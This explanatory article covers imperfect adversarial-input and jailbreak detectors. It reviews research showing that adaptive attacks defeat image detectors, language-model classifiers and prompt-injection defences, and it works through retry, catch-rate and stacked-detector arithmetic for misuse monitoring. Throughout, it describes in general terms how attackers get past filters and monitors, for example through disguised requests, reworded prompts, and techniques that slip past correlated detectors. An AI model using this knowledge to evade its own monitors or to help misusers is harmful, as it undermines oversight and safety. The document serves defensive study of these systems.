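# Imperfect detection of adversarial inputs when attackers can retry

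## What is an adversarial input detector, and what makes one imperfect?

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered or worded to make a machine-learning system mishandle it in the way they want. A detector checks whether an input is adversarial or contains a request the operator prohibits, so that the system can block, flag or record it. Researchers first built detectors for image classifiers, and AI companies now use them with their chatbots. Attackers who study a detector usually get past it. Most people in the field accept this but disagree about whether a detector with known weaknesses is still worth deploying.

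### An altered photograph and a disguised request

The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, a neural network that classifies images, labelled the first a panda and the second, with high confidence, a gibbon. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes a higher-stakes case, in which an attacker could use stickers or paint to make a self-driving car's software read a stop sign as a yield sign.

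Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial inputs as the combined effect of many small changes. A simple classifier multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker can shift every value by up to ε, and the weights have an average size of m, the sum can shift by as much as ε × m × n. A photograph has a very large n, so changes too small to see add up to a large change in the output. They argued that neural networks behave enough like this simple classifier to share the weakness. A person may therefore be unable to tell by eye that a picture has been altered.

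Attackers of language models change the wording instead. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past an AI system's safeguards, such as a chatbot's training to decline requests for weapon-making instructions. Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers from the GPT-4 period, describes users who switched to another language to get past content filters or framed a forbidden request as part of a script for a play. A jailbreaker can rewrite the whole prompt as long as it still gets a useful answer, whereas someone altering an image usually has to stay close to the original.

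Some jailbreaks work once, for one question. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, is mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of prohibited requests. A single answer would be of little help to a non-expert trying to make a chemical weapon, who would need detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions and could not check them.

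In a prompt injection, an attacker other than the user hides instructions in content that the AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the user may never notice.

### Making the model robust, or detecting the attack

An operator can try to make the model itself robust, so that it labels the altered panda a panda and declines the disguised request, or leave the model unchanged and try to detect the attack. Carlini and Wagner explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) that image researchers turned to detection because most attempts to classify altered images correctly had failed.

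*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) formally defines robustness for classifiers with and without a detector. Suppose an image x has the correct label y, and an attacker may replace x with any image within a distance ε of it. A classifier is robust on x if it outputs y for x and for every possible replacement. A classifier that can also output "reject" is robust on x if it outputs y for x and either y or "reject" for each replacement. Without the requirement to output y for x, a program that rejected everything would count as robust.

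Rejecting an altered picture is closer in difficulty to classifying it than it seems, even though a program that rejects the picture doesn't have to work out what it shows. Tramèr proved that any detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at distance ε/2, although the construction involves a search too slow for practical use. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half that many.

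Chatbots use both approaches together. Training the model to refuse is an attempt at robustness, and a separate program that checks the conversation is a detector, so an attacker has to get past both.

### Where input classifiers sit

An input classifier is a detector that screens requests to a deployed AI system before or while the main model answers. Sharma and colleagues used two classifiers. The first examined the whole prompt before the main model began its answer. As the model wrote, the second estimated at each new token (a word or part of a word) how likely the finished answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a set level, the system stopped the answer.

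An answer can look innocent to anyone who has not seen the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore replaced separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt first and then checks the answer in light of the prompt. In the production version, every exchange passes through a linear probe, a very small classifier that works on numbers the main model has already computed. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a stronger check that uses more compute.

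Such classifiers learn what to flag from examples. Sharma and colleagues wrote a list of rules, the "constitution" of their title, that permits things like explaining high-school chemistry and forbids things like acquiring restricted chemicals. They then used language models to generate many sample conversations, some permitted and some forbidden, and trained the classifiers on them. Their rules concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company may screen closely for these subjects and much less closely for most others it prohibits.

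Further checks can run after the conversation is over. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the safeguards around the company's Astra model, lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection. Some of these checks use stateful detection, which looks at a series of queries together, because a message that seems harmless alone may not seem harmless alongside the twenty before it. Sharma and colleagues compare such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an attack succeeds only if the holes in the slices line up.

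All of this assumes that the operator runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, can run it without a classifier.

### What a system can do with a detection

A detection has no effect until the system or its operator responds to it. Operators have four responses and often combine them.

- They can block the attempt, by refusing the input or cutting the answer short. The attacker sees at once that the attempt failed, and may try another.
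- They can flag it, which means marking the query as suspicious without necessarily refusing it. In the two-stage system of Cunningham and colleagues a flag from the first classifier only triggers the second, and the user notices nothing unless the second also scores the exchange as harmful. Any attempt that a detector marks as suspicious is a flagged query, whether or not anyone acts on it.
- They can alert a person. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, looking also at the surrounding conversation and at behaviour over time, because an automated system may pick up a signal without capturing the intent behind it.
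- They can act against the account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists warnings, limits on access and termination, and gives users a right to appeal. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and where a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Account action here covers all of these, from a warning to a referral to the authorities.

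The responses have different requirements. Blocking works even on an anonymous visitor. Human review needs staff with time to read, and action against an account works only if the attacker would mind losing it. Operators can also vary how strictly they respond. For example, OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company considers higher risk.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

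Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which a score counts as a detection. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial or prohibited inputs that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Carlini and Wagner tested two detectors on small colour photographs, a kind of image for which the detectors' inventors had made no claims. At a threshold that caught 70% of the altered photographs, the detectors also flagged 40% of the harmless ones.

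Operators therefore tend to choose the false positive rate they can tolerate and accept the true positive rate that comes with it. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of one main classifier so that, running alone, it would flag 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For the classifier that runs before it and uses less compute, they started from the true positive rate instead. They set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their in-house attack examples, which sent about 10% of all traffic on to the second check. That rate would be far too high if flagged requests were refused, but it is workable when they are only checked again.

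An attacker cares about two slightly different numbers. The bypass rate, b, is the chance that one attempt gets past the detector and does what the attacker wants. It can be lower than the share of attacks the detector misses, because the main model may still refuse or the disguise may spoil the answer. The catch rate, c, is the chance that one attempt leads to action against the attacker, such as a ban. If attackers make 1,000 attempts, of which 10 work, 30 lead to account action, and 960 are blocked with no further consequence, then b is 0.01 and c is 0.03. So a detector can block nearly every attempt even though few attempts lead to action against the attacker. Both rates are per attempt, and an attacker can usually try more than once.

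### What the attacker knows

A detector's true positive rate depends on the attacks it is tested on, so changing the attacks changes the rate even if the detector stays the same. The most important change comes from adaptive attackers, who know or probe the defence and design their attacks around it. Someone who copies an old jailbreak from a website without knowing anything about the defence is not adaptive.

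Carlini and Wagner tested detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The "zero-knowledge" attacker does not know that a detector exists. The "limited-knowledge" attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how it was trained, but does not have the detector itself. The "perfect-knowledge" attacker knows everything, including the detector's parameters. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also includes the attacker's knowledge among the criteria in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025), along with the attacker's goals and capabilities.

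Security researchers also distinguish between white-box access, where the attacker sees the detector's internals, and black-box access, where the attacker sees only its responses. For a commercial chatbot, those responses may be just an answer or a refusal. Black-box attacks are harder, but the attacker can still learn about the detector. Companies such as Anthropic have published papers about their defences, and each refusal gives a little information about where the threshold lies.

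### The dispute over deployment

Those who favour deploying imperfect detectors argue that a detector increases the money, time, skill and risk of exposure needed to get one working attack. Many people who would type a harmful request into a chatbot would not work for days to get around a classifier, so the detector turns them away, along with everyone who relies on blunt requests and old jailbreaks. If others persist, their failed attempts can be flagged, and a run of flags can alert a reviewer, who can close the account or involve the police. On this view, the defender does not have to stop every attempt, because a dangerous project needs many answers and it is enough to notice the attacker before the last of them. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* considers this possibility and examines how a company could contain the worst misuse of its models while they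 remain open to jailbreaks. Clifford points out that monitoring also reveals new attacks, so the company can fix the weaknesses they exploit.

Sceptics reply that a determined attacker gets past the detector with little effort and can then post the working jailbreak for others to use, including the unskilled attackers whom the detector was supposed to stop. If the jailbreak works the first time, these attackers leave no run of failures for a reviewer to notice. A ban does little to stop someone who can open another account in a few minutes. Sceptics also argue that a company that measures its detector against known attacks may be reassured by the result and release a more dangerous model, or neglect protections that do not depend on recognising the attack. Honest users also have to put up with false alarms. If the sceptics are right, an imperfect detector can leave a company worse off than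 having none, because without one it would at least know that it was exposed.

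## How easily do attackers who know the detector get past it?

The sceptics' best evidence comes from researchers who tried hard to defeat detectors. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of altered images, proposed by other researchers in seven papers within about a year, and got past all ten. Later teams got much the same result against newer defences, including those around language models.

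### Ten detectors and two sets of images

Some of the ten detectors used a second neural network trained to tell altered pictures from untouched ones. Others ran statistical tests on the picture or blurred it before classifying it. Carlini and Wagner attacked them on two standard collections, MNIST (70,000 tiny greyscale pictures of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (60,000 tiny colour photographs of things like trucks and aeroplanes). They scored each detector by how much an attacker had to distort a picture to get past it, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. People are more likely to notice larger distortions.

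Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had believed, even against a zero-knowledge attacker, often because the inventors' tests were weak. One detector, which took its input from the inner layers of the image classifier, caught 99% of photographs altered by simple, older attacks. Against a stronger attack that was also not designed to evade the detector, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of harmless photographs.

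Another detector relied on a statistical difference between altered and genuine MNIST digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the blank border around each digit, where pixels in genuine images are almost always exactly zero and the attack had raised them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border.

Attackers with perfect knowledge of the detector got past all ten that Carlini and Wagner tested. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One of those two compared a picture's internal representation with those of training pictures that had the same label. On digits, it nearly doubled the distortion an attacker needed, enough that people might begin to see the changes. It didn't help on photographs, because 80% of the time the altered photograph looked more typical of its class than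 the original did.

The detector that held up best added randomness. It ran the classifier about thirty times on the same picture, switching off some of the network's units at random each time, and treated disagreement between the runs as a sign of tampering. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it failed, with the detector catching 60% of the altered pictures. They changed the attack and succeeded 98% of the time. The distortion required on photographs rose about fivefold but stayed too small to see. They considered this the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken.

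Keeping the detector's parameters secret helped very little. A limited-knowledge attacker succeeded 98% of the time both against one of the detectors and against a classifier with no detector, and the average distortion differed by only 4% between the two cases.

### Combining weak detectors

Combining several weak detectors does not always make a strong one. If three detectors each missed one altered picture in ten, and their misses were unrelated, all three would miss only one picture in a thousand. But in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three combinations on samples of 100 images and beat all of them.

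A combined detector called feature squeezing compared the classifier's output on the original picture with its output on two simplified copies, one with fewer shades of colour and one smoothed. Its inventors had reported 99.74% detection accuracy on an even mix of harmless and altered digits when attackers did not know about it. Warren He and colleagues, who designed their attacks with knowledge of the detector, got past it on every picture they tried. On photographs, beating the combination took less distortion than beating the colour reduction alone.

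They also combined three detectors that different teams had designed separately, and flagged a picture if any of the three flagged it. Attackers then needed 60% more distortion than with no detector, but the distortion was still invisible. The detectors' misses were related. Pictures built to fool just one detector also fooled another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair. An attacker who knows about all three can also search for pictures that all three miss, which in Sharma and colleagues' Swiss-cheese comparison means looking for the place where the holes line up.

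The table gives the average distortion that attackers needed with and without each detector. The two studies differed in their classifiers and attackers' goals, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Detector | Images | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second neural network (Carlini and Wagner) | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Second network reading inner layers (Carlini and Wagner) | Photographs | 0.169 | 0.227 |
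| Comparison with training pictures (Carlini and Wagner) | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Repeated runs with randomness (Carlini and Wagner) | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Feature squeezing (He and colleagues) | Digits | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing (He and colleagues) | Photographs | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| Committee of specialist classifiers (He and colleagues) | Digits | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three separate detectors together (He and colleagues) | Photographs | 0.11 | 0.18 |

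He et al. call even the 4.76 for digits very small, but it is above the 3.81 at which Carlini and Wagner thought people would begin to notice. So some detectors did make the attacker's job harder on simple images. On photographs, which are closer to what a deployed system handles, the attacker could still hide the changes every time.

### What "raises the bar" would have to mean

Inventors of detectors often fall back on the more modest claim that their detector "raises the bar" for attackers. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) used the phrase in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*. Their detector removes noise from a picture, more heavily if the picture is simple, and flags the picture if this changes the classifier's label. When attackers did not know about the detector, it caught 95% of 21,673 altered pictures and wrongly flagged about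 2% of harmless ones. Attackers who knew about it succeeded on 67.37% of pictures. Liang and colleagues compared this with the nearly 100% success rate that attackers had achieved against several of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 67% is the success rate of one attack, run by the detector's own inventors, and a better attack could only raise it. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt against the randomised detector would have made that detector look good too. The figure also gives little indication of how much effort an attack takes. An attacker who can use any of several pictures loses little when a third of them fail.

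The amount of distortion an attack needs is also a limited measure of a detector's strength. It matters when a person will look at the picture, but Liang and colleagues concede that a visibly altered image still works where nobody checks. An attacker targeting a chatbot usually has no original prompt to stay close to. A detector meant for deployment should be judged by how much money, time, skill and risk of exposure one working attack requires.

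Testers could measure this by giving equally skilled attackers the same goal on the same system, with and without the detector, and recording how often they succeed at each level of spending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers succeed half the time after spending $100 on the unprotected system. If they have to spend $10,000 to do as well against the detector, it has multiplied their cost by 100 at that success rate. If they need only $110, it has raised their cost by 10%. Testers couldn't tell these cases apart from a single success rate at a single budget.

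Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend something similar for images. Researchers should plot attack success against the distortion allowed, and extend the plot until attacks succeed every time. They should also check that doubling an attack's running time no longer helps, since otherwise the attack may have stopped too early. For a defence that rejects inputs, they should show how accuracy on harmless inputs falls as the threshold becomes stricter.

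Above all, defenders should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, which cryptographers follow by making the algorithm public and keeping only the key secret. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system, which would rule out keeping a detector's general design secret.

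They also explain why ordinary testing is a poor guide. A system that fails on one input in a billion has less than a 0.1% chance of showing a failure in a million random tests, so it would look perfect, but an attacker would search for the input that fails. They see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence, and report that Carlini and Wagner regret not having said so plainly in 2017. That is sound advice for finding out whether a defence can be broken, but a company deciding whether to deploy one also has to consider people who will never try very hard, and the results on unaware attackers are relevant to them.

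### Thirteen defences whose inventors had tried to break them

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommended testing every new defence with an adaptive attack, which is one built after the defence is fully specified and limited only by the threat model (the stated assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and powers). Almost no defence papers included such a test in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did in 2020.

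In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested whether newer defences were more robust. They chose thirteen from leading machine-learning conferences to cover a range of ideas, and got past all of them. In most cases, they reduced the defended classifier's accuracy under attack to that of a baseline model. They contacted the inventors of every defence. One team did not reply, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked.

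Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. The inventors had often tested their defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting it to their own. Many had also claimed that their defence worked even better when combined with adversarial training, which means training a classifier on altered pictures with the correct labels. Many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

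Several of the thirteen defences were detectors. The inventors' own tests, even adaptive ones, had overstated how well the defences worked. But no single attack beat all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. So an attacker of this sort needs skill and has to spend time on each defence, until someone publishes a working attack on it.

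### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr proved in 2021 that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2, which helps to explain the long run of failures. If an attacker moves an original picture x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂, the new classifier first runs the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier uses the label the detector gives it. Otherwise, the classifier searches all the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts and uses that picture's label.

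The search always finds a picture that the detector accepts, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and a robust detector accepts x. Any picture it finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and x̂ is within ε/2 of x, so the picture is within ε of x. Within that distance, a robust detector either rejects a picture or labels it correctly, so the accepted picture gets the right label.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε, though this detector may also reject some harmless pictures. With unlimited computation, detecting altered pictures would therefore be easier than classifying them by at most a factor of two in distance.

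The search is too slow to use in practice, so the proof is useful mainly for checking published claims. Tramèr argues that, on current evidence, a lack of training data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. Claiming to detect attacks at distance ε should therefore be about as surprising as claiming to classify correctly at ε/2.

He applied the check to fourteen published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he added the false positive rate, the rate of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate to get an upper limit on the total failure rate. For one CIFAR-10 detector these were 20%, 19% and 5%, so its inventors were in effect claiming at least 56% robust accuracy at distance 4. The best known classifier achieved 10% at distance 2. Twelve of the fourteen claims implied classifiers far better than any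 that existed, yet none of the inventors mentioned such a breakthrough. More likely, most of them had tested against fixed attacks and then generalised to all attacks. One team claimed to detect changes to digits at a distance greater than the average gap between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. At that distance an attacker can often turn the image into a genuine example of a different digit.

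The proof does not rule out robust detection, and Tramèr notes that human vision is usually taken as evidence that robust classification is possible. An unlimited search might also be more powerful than current evidence suggests, in which case a good detector would not imply a good practical classifier.

The argument also depends on a measure of distance in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. Tramèr points out that the usual measure for stickers on a picture lacks this property. Rewording a prompt is even further from the setting of the proof, because there is no agreed way to measure how far apart two requests are. The result therefore gives a reason to doubt claims about language-model detectors but does not prove anything about them. It also does not cover a detector that misses one attack in ten, which fails the definition of robustness but still lets the defender respond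 to the other nine.

### Defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve published defences for language models against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

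Two defences that add or repeat instructions in the prompt let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. A model trained to ignore injected instructions let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs the model a second time with a different, hidden task and flags any action that appears in both runs. Attackers with no explicit knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for attackers who knew its published design, so secrecy gave only limited protection.

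Four of the twelve were stand-alone detectors. Three, including Google's commercial Model Armor, let adaptive attacks through more than 90% of the time, and PIGuard, the fourth, did so 71% of the time. Many successful injections did not look harmful out of context, so a stricter threshold would also have flagged far more harmless text. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still got through when several detectors were stacked.

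They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every scenario. People were still better than programs at attacking language models, at least in late 2025, although simple programs had been better than people at attacking image classifiers.

These figures do not measure how much effort the attacks took. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large computing resources, and they say they aimed to learn whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. The automated attacks on the detectors also received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each try, which is more than a commercial chatbot normally reveals. A 90% success rate after a long search also does not mean that b is 0.9, because b is the bypass rate for a single attempt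 and could be far lower if each success came after hundreds of failures. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors a "useful—but limited" component, because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

Work from 2026 has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes similar failures among defences that examine a language model's internal activations instead of its text. In one case, another team reached a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers with only three changes to the original evaluators' attack. Nasr and colleagues also beat Circuit Breakers, a training method, every time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports that jailbreak defences repeatedly remain vulnerable under adaptive testing. It concludes that current techniques can offer bounded robustness against strong attackers, and that how robust a defence appears depends on the attack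 budget.

However, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one defence that withstood an automated attacker that learned from its failures. The attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups, trying to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested with their default safety settings, all leaked every secret. The successful defence was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each response before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

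If those attacks had been independent, zero successes in 15,000 would put b below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. They were not independent, and the attacker was a program, so a skilled person might do better. The filter probably also had an easier job than most detectors, because it was looking for a specific secret placed in the system beforehand. A classifier guarding against weapons advice has to recognise a harmful answer in whatever words the attacker can get the model to use.

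## What happens to a detection rate when the attacker can try again?

If a filter lets through one attack in 5,000, an attacker who loses nothing by failing can send 5,000 attempts and have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Whether a detection rate is good enough therefore depends on what the attacker loses with each failed attempt.

### Free attempts, and attempts that can end the attack

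Suppose each attempt bypasses the detector with probability b, attempts are independent, and the attacker faces no penalty for failing. Then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − b)^n, so the chance of at least one bypass is 1 − (1 − b)^n. With b = 2% and n = 100, that chance is about 87%.

Now suppose the operator permanently bans attackers the first time it catches them. Each attempt ends in a bypass (probability b), a catch (probability c) or a block with no further consequence. After a block, the attacker tries again with the same odds, so only the first attempt that ends in a bypass or a catch matters. The chance that this attempt is a bypass is b / (b + c). With b still 2% and c = 10%, that is 0.02 / 0.12, or about 17%.

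Some attackers will keep going after a success until they are banned. The chance that such an attacker collects at least m bypasses is (b / (b + c))^m. Summing this over m ≥ 1 gives an average of b / c bypasses per attacker, here 0.2, or one bypass for every five attackers banned.

The table gives the chance of at least one bypass against this detector, with b = 2% and c = 10% throughout.

| Attempts allowed | Failures cost nothing | One catch ends the attack |
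|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 12% |
| 50 | 64% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 17% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 17% |

In the right-hand column, five out of six attackers never get through, no matter how long they keep trying. The middle column alone would make the detector seem useless against anyone who can spend an afternoon retrying.

The two cases also require different improvements. If the attacker can fail without consequence, the catch rate c makes no difference, and halving b to 1% only lowers the chance of a success within 100 attempts from 87% to 63%. If one catch ends the attack, only the ratio of b to c matters, so either halving b or doubling c cuts the attacker's chance from 17% to 9%.

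Most real systems fall between the two, because a banned attacker may be able to open another account. With ten accounts, the attacker in this example has a 1 − (5/6)^10, or 84%, chance of at least one bypass. The attacker loses c / b accounts per bypass on average, which is five here, so each bypass costs about five times the price of an account.

### Why a 5% catch rate might be enough

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote most of the 2024 post from Redwood Research, applied this reasoning to bioterrorism. He imagined a company selling access to a model that could help a small team of non-experts build a biological weapon. The company relies on an ensemble of different AI monitors to check each query and answer, and human experts read whatever the monitors find most suspicious. He did not assume that the model itself would reliably refuse. His argument has four premises.

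- Harm takes many queries. Greenblatt thinks the team would need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, so at least hundreds of queries and possibly thousands. For simplicity his calculation uses 100.
- One catch is enough. Users must prove their identity, for example with a passport, before they can reach the biology model. A banned user cannot easily come back, and the company can refer the case to the FBI.
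- The monitors catch at least 5% of a competent attacker's queries, while sending the human experts only 0.1% of harmless ones.
- Attackers cannot practise against the monitors, because the company bans them before they have made many tries.

The attacker escapes detection on one query with probability 0.95 and on all 100 with probability 0.95^100, about 0.6%. So the company catches the attacker and stops the project by the last query about 99.4% of the time. This is the formula for m bypasses before a catch, with b = 95%, c = 5% and m = 100.

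The share of attackers caught depends heavily on how many queries they need. At the same 5% catch rate, the company catches 79% of attackers who need 30 queries and 40% of those who need ten. Greenblatt mentions a rival view that a model could be dangerous by giving between one and 30 really good answers, such as a high-level idea or a pointer to the right source. He doubts that this would help a bioterrorist much, but says it might be a crux. A company that accepted the rival view would need a far better detector.

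For cybercrime he expects the number to be much larger. Criminals can already hire hackers, so an AI model adds to the harm mainly by making hacking cheaper, and he suggests that keeping misuse below about 100,000 queries might be enough to hold the damage under $100 million. The monitors would then not need to be as reliable. But a company may not be able to demand passports from everyone who uses its main product, which would make bans harder to enforce.

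Greenblatt also proposes a test in which a red team (testers who play the attacker), including biologists and language-model experts, would try to get through about 50 varied bioterrorism queries. The team would know the general design of the defences and could practise on a copy built from open models. The company should go ahead only if such teams have a very high probability of being caught. If the true chance of catching each query were 5%, a team making 50 queries would be caught 92% of the time.

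### O'Gara's objection

Greenblatt was replying to Aidan O'Gara's *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023). O'Gara wanted more research on making models themselves withstand attack, and he doubted that monitoring could replace it. He pointed out that monitors are also machine-learning systems, and that attackers often beat detectors in 50% or even 100% of attempts. A company with a poor monitor would have to pay people to read many more conversations or miss much more misuse.

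Greenblatt answered that the company's monitor only needs to catch 5% of the attacker's queries. He also expected that the high attack success rates came from researchers who could keep refining an attack against something weaker than an ensemble. O'Gara agreed that this was true of the paper he had cited, but said others had done about as well against models like Claude, which has several layers of defence. As far as he knew, though, Claude's developer did not ban people who attempted misuse, so nobody had tested that part of the plan. He thought bans would probably help a lot.

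By the end, O'Gara and Greenblatt disagreed mostly about the future. O'Gara thought that Claude 2, a 2023 model, could probably already catch 5% of dangerous queries while wrongly flagging no more than 0.1% of safe ones. He worried that attacks would improve, especially on models that accept images, until they regularly got past monitors more than 95% of the time and monitors no longer caught the 5% that the argument assumes. Greenblatt replied that, for biology at least, a monitor could ignore the images and judge the model's written answer.

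Later research on adaptive attacks has not settled the matter. Nasr and colleagues attacked detectors using feedback from every try. Greenblatt's plan is meant to deny attackers that feedback, so their results show what happens if the plan fails to do so. O'Gara suggested a more direct experiment in which researchers would hide 100 malicious queries among a trillion, and a defender with a fixed budget for human review would try to find them.

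### Two hundred attackers

If each attacker has a 0.6% chance of escape and 200 people try independently, 1.2 of them will succeed on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 70%. Greenblatt raises this problem of many attackers himself and answers that the company should adopt a rule in advance. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into people trying to build biological weapons with the model, the company would have to close the service or make the monitoring substantially more reliable.

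The arithmetic supports this reply, at least when attempts are independent. If all 200 started at once, the monitors would catch about ten of them on their first query, long before anyone reached the hundredth. Raising the catch rate only from 5% to 6.5% would then make escape five times less likely. But the human experts have to review flagged queries quickly, because attackers can keep trying in the meantime. Greenblatt suggests pausing accounts that have many queries waiting for review.

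### When some attackers always escape

Multiplying 0.95 by itself 100 times is valid only if each query carries an independent 5% risk of detection. Suppose half of all attackers know a technique that the monitors never catch, such as a disguise that gets past every check, and the monitors catch the other half on 10% of their queries. The average catch rate is still 5%, but after 100 queries the monitors have caught only about 50% of attackers, because they have caught nearly everyone in the second half and nobody in the first.

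With 200 attackers, about 100 would now succeed instead of one or two. The company would still open far more than three investigations, so Greenblatt's rule would take effect, and closing the service would stop everybody. If the company improved its monitors instead, it would probably train them on the attacks it had caught and miss the technique that was working. If the technique spread to all the attackers, there would be no investigations, so the company would have no reason to apply the rule.

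A test in which 1,000 different attackers each sent one query would not reveal the problem, because the monitors would catch about 50 of them in both cases. Testers can tell the cases apart only by having the same attackers send many queries each, as Greenblatt's red teams would. They also need several teams, as he recommends. In the example, a single team has a 50% chance of not knowing the technique. The monitors would then almost certainly catch that team within 50 queries, and the company would be wrongly reassured. With five teams, the chance that none of them knows the technique is about 3%.

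When the chance of an event varies between attackers, the event is less likely to happen at least once in n tries than if every attacker had the same average chance. This hurts the defender when the event is a catch and helps when it is a bypass. If half of all attackers bypass a detector 4% of the time and the rest never do, the average b is 2%, but 100 unpenalized attempts succeed for about 49% of attackers, not the 87% expected if every attacker had a 2% chance per attempt. The usual objection to detectors, that enough tries make a bypass nearly certain however small b is, therefore also depends on the attempts being independent.

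### Several detectors in a row

Stacking detectors helps less when they miss the same attacks, though operators often assume that the misses are independent. If three detectors each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. Now suppose 5% of attacks use a disguise that defeats every detector of this kind, and only the remaining misses are independent. Each detector still misses 10% when tested alone, but two together let through about 5.3% and three about 5.0%. Adding more detectors of this kind cannot bring the figure below 5%.

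Detectors that look at different things should share fewer weaknesses. Anthropic makes this argument for auto mode, a set of safeguards for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Probes inspect the content the agent reads, and a classifier can block dangerous actions it tries to take. Anthropic says that these two layers "fail independently". In a browser test, prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards, and in 0.08% (one attempt out of 1,290) with auto mode. But the test measured the two layers only together, so it doesn't show whether they fail independently.

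Anthropic reports its coding test results without the probes and with only the probes added, which gives a partial check on whether the probes and the models fail independently. If the probes' misses were unrelated to the models' own mistakes, the probes should cut the attack success rate by roughly the same proportion for every model. The cut was between 55% and 76% for three models, but only 9% for the fourth, Claude Mythos 5, from 0.45% to 0.41% of attempts. The Mythos result rests on about 35 successful attacks, and the probes may have differed between models, so it is weak evidence of a shared weakness. It is still a reason to measure layers together before multiplying their miss rates.

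### What repeated attacks on real models show

Some system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and safety that developers publish at release, now give the success rate of prompt injections after different numbers of attempts. This lets us compare real attacks with the formula. Most of the public figures come from Anthropic. When the card for Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, VentureBeat presented Anthropic as the only developer publishing such numbers.

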